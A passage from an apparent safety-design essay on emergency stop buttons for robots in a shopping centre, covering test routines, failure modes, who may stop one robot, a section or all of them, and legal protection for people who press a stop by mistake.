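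| Press four of the 24 wall stations | Daily, in rotation | Each station gets a test every six days |
| Press one of the humanoid's posts | Before each performance, in rotation | The test also checks that it can still sit down |
| Drive the routes and record radio gaps | Monthly, and after building work | A new metal shopfront could block the signal |
| Stop a loaded robot on the steepest ramp | Monthly | A level floor doesn't test the brakes |
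| Set off the fire alarm with robots near the doors | Every three months | It tests the doors and robots together |

### What can go wrong

| Cause | Effect | How staff find out | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | The robot keeps going | Bumper contacts, cameras or a shout | Low speed, protective stops and guards with portable stops |
| Someone breaks, glues or covers a button | A press may do nothing | Wiring checks and daily tests | A second button on the robot, and the wall stations |
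| Pranksters press repeatedly | Robots stand idle and guards lose patience | Counts for each station | Small sections, and a guard posted nearby at busy times |
| A robot's battery dies | It stops wherever it is and can't clear a doorway | Low-charge warnings, then silence on the shared screen | Spring brakes, a small reserve battery for lights and voice, and early charging |
| Someone or something blocks the radio | Every robot in the section halts | Missed heartbeats from several robots at once | The robots stay still, and their own buttons don't need radio |
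| A robot stops in a fire exit | People can't get out, or a fire door can't close | Door sensors and the robot's position | Brake levers, and a ban on waiting in doorways |
| A robot is holding or pinning someone | The pressure remains after the stop | The person at the scene, the voice line or cameras | No grip on the humanoid, and levers to roll a wheeled robot away |
| One robot ignores the wall station | People approach it thinking it has stopped | No confirmation within three seconds | The KEEP AWAY message, the robot's own button and its separate power circuit |

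A guard frees a trapped person by using the brake lever, without restarting the robot. Guards practise this on a dummy. The humanoid's attendant also needs to know how to swing its arms aside by hand once the power is off.

The hardest failure to fix is nobody pressing the button, because no sensor can detect a shopper who thinks someone else will act. MiR's *General safety precautions* tells owners to teach personnel working near a robot how to use its emergency stop. The centre can teach its shop workers, some of whom will be near most robots for most of the day, by having them press the buttons during the morning tests.

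If pranks keep happening at one station, the centre posts a guard there before it considers moving the button. If it disables a station during opening hours, it always covers the station and marks it out of order.

### Who may stop what

Perez argues that any stopping system has to settle four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The answers differ for the three controls.

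| | Robot's button | Wall station | Whole-centre stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it stop? | One robot | Every robot in a section | All 19 robots |
| Who may use it? | Anyone | Anyone | The duty manager or control room |
| What evidence is enough? | An honest belief that someone may get hurt | The same | Trouble in two or more sections, or a manufacturer's warning |
| Whose knowledge counts? | That of the person at the scene | The same | That of staff who can see all the reports |

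A shopper who sees a foot under a wheel knows enough to stop that robot, but not enough to tell whether the other 18 are dangerous. Perez recounts how an American court blocked a ban on deepwater oil drilling in 2010 because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. That case concerned legal powers, but one press of a stop button is similarly weak evidence that robots from three other manufacturers are dangerous.

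Shoppers and shop workers can still ask for a wider stop. Similarly, any employee at a California oil refinery may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. If people press emergency stops in two sections of the centre within five minutes, an automatic alert prompts the control room to decide whether to widen the stop. The manager should stop everything if the robots involved run the same software and there is no obvious harmless explanation.

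People who press the stop by mistake need clearer protection than the law usually gives. The "reasonable cause" test in Transport for London's byelaws might not cover a frightened child, or someone who has never seen a robot, if their reason for pressing seems unreasonable afterwards. The centre's rule protects anyone who honestly thought somebody might get hurt. To penalise a suspected prankster, the centre must show that they didn't think so. Its contracts bar shops and robot owners from claiming their losses from the person who pressed.

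This puts the cost of mistakes on the businesses that profit from the robots. The centre can't sign away the rights of outsiders, such as a visitor who trips over a stopped robot, so it buys insurance that covers both itself and the person who pressed the emergency stop.

### Should strangers be able to stop a whole section?

The best argument for restricting the wall stations to staff is that the public already has a button on every robot. A parent whose child is caught under a delivery robot might run ten metres to the wall instead of pressing the button on the robot. A section stop also halts robots that were doing no harm, and one of them might block a wheelchair user's path. Guards have portable stops and know the building. If the owner gets tired of pranks, they may remove all the public buttons, including the ones on the robots.

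But a guard in this centre takes three minutes to arrive. A robot that strikes once a second could land 180 blows in that time, compared with about ten before a bystander reaches the stop on the wall. Trained people also don't always use the stops they have. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of the unstable landing approaches they are required to abandon. Most of those landings presumably end well, so the finding doesn't show that guards would ignore an injured person, but it shows that training and a clear rule may not be enough. The station assistant at Clapham Common had authority to open the train's doors and still waited for permission.

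The centre opens the wall stations to everyone. One prank a month per station would take up 54 robot-hours and about 40 hours of guards' time a year, which is worthwhile if open access prevents even one serious injury over several years. The worry about parents running to the wall is reasonable, and the centre can test it by checking the log for how far each robot was from the person who pressed the stop. If people often pass a robot's own button on the way to the wall, the centre should make that button bigger.

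The decision depends heavily on the sections being small. In a hall with 100 robots and one guard, a single press at a wall station would result in 89 lost robot-hours by the same formula. An owner who couldn't divide such a hall would have a much stronger case for reserving the zone stop for staff, provided a staff member was always close enough to use it.
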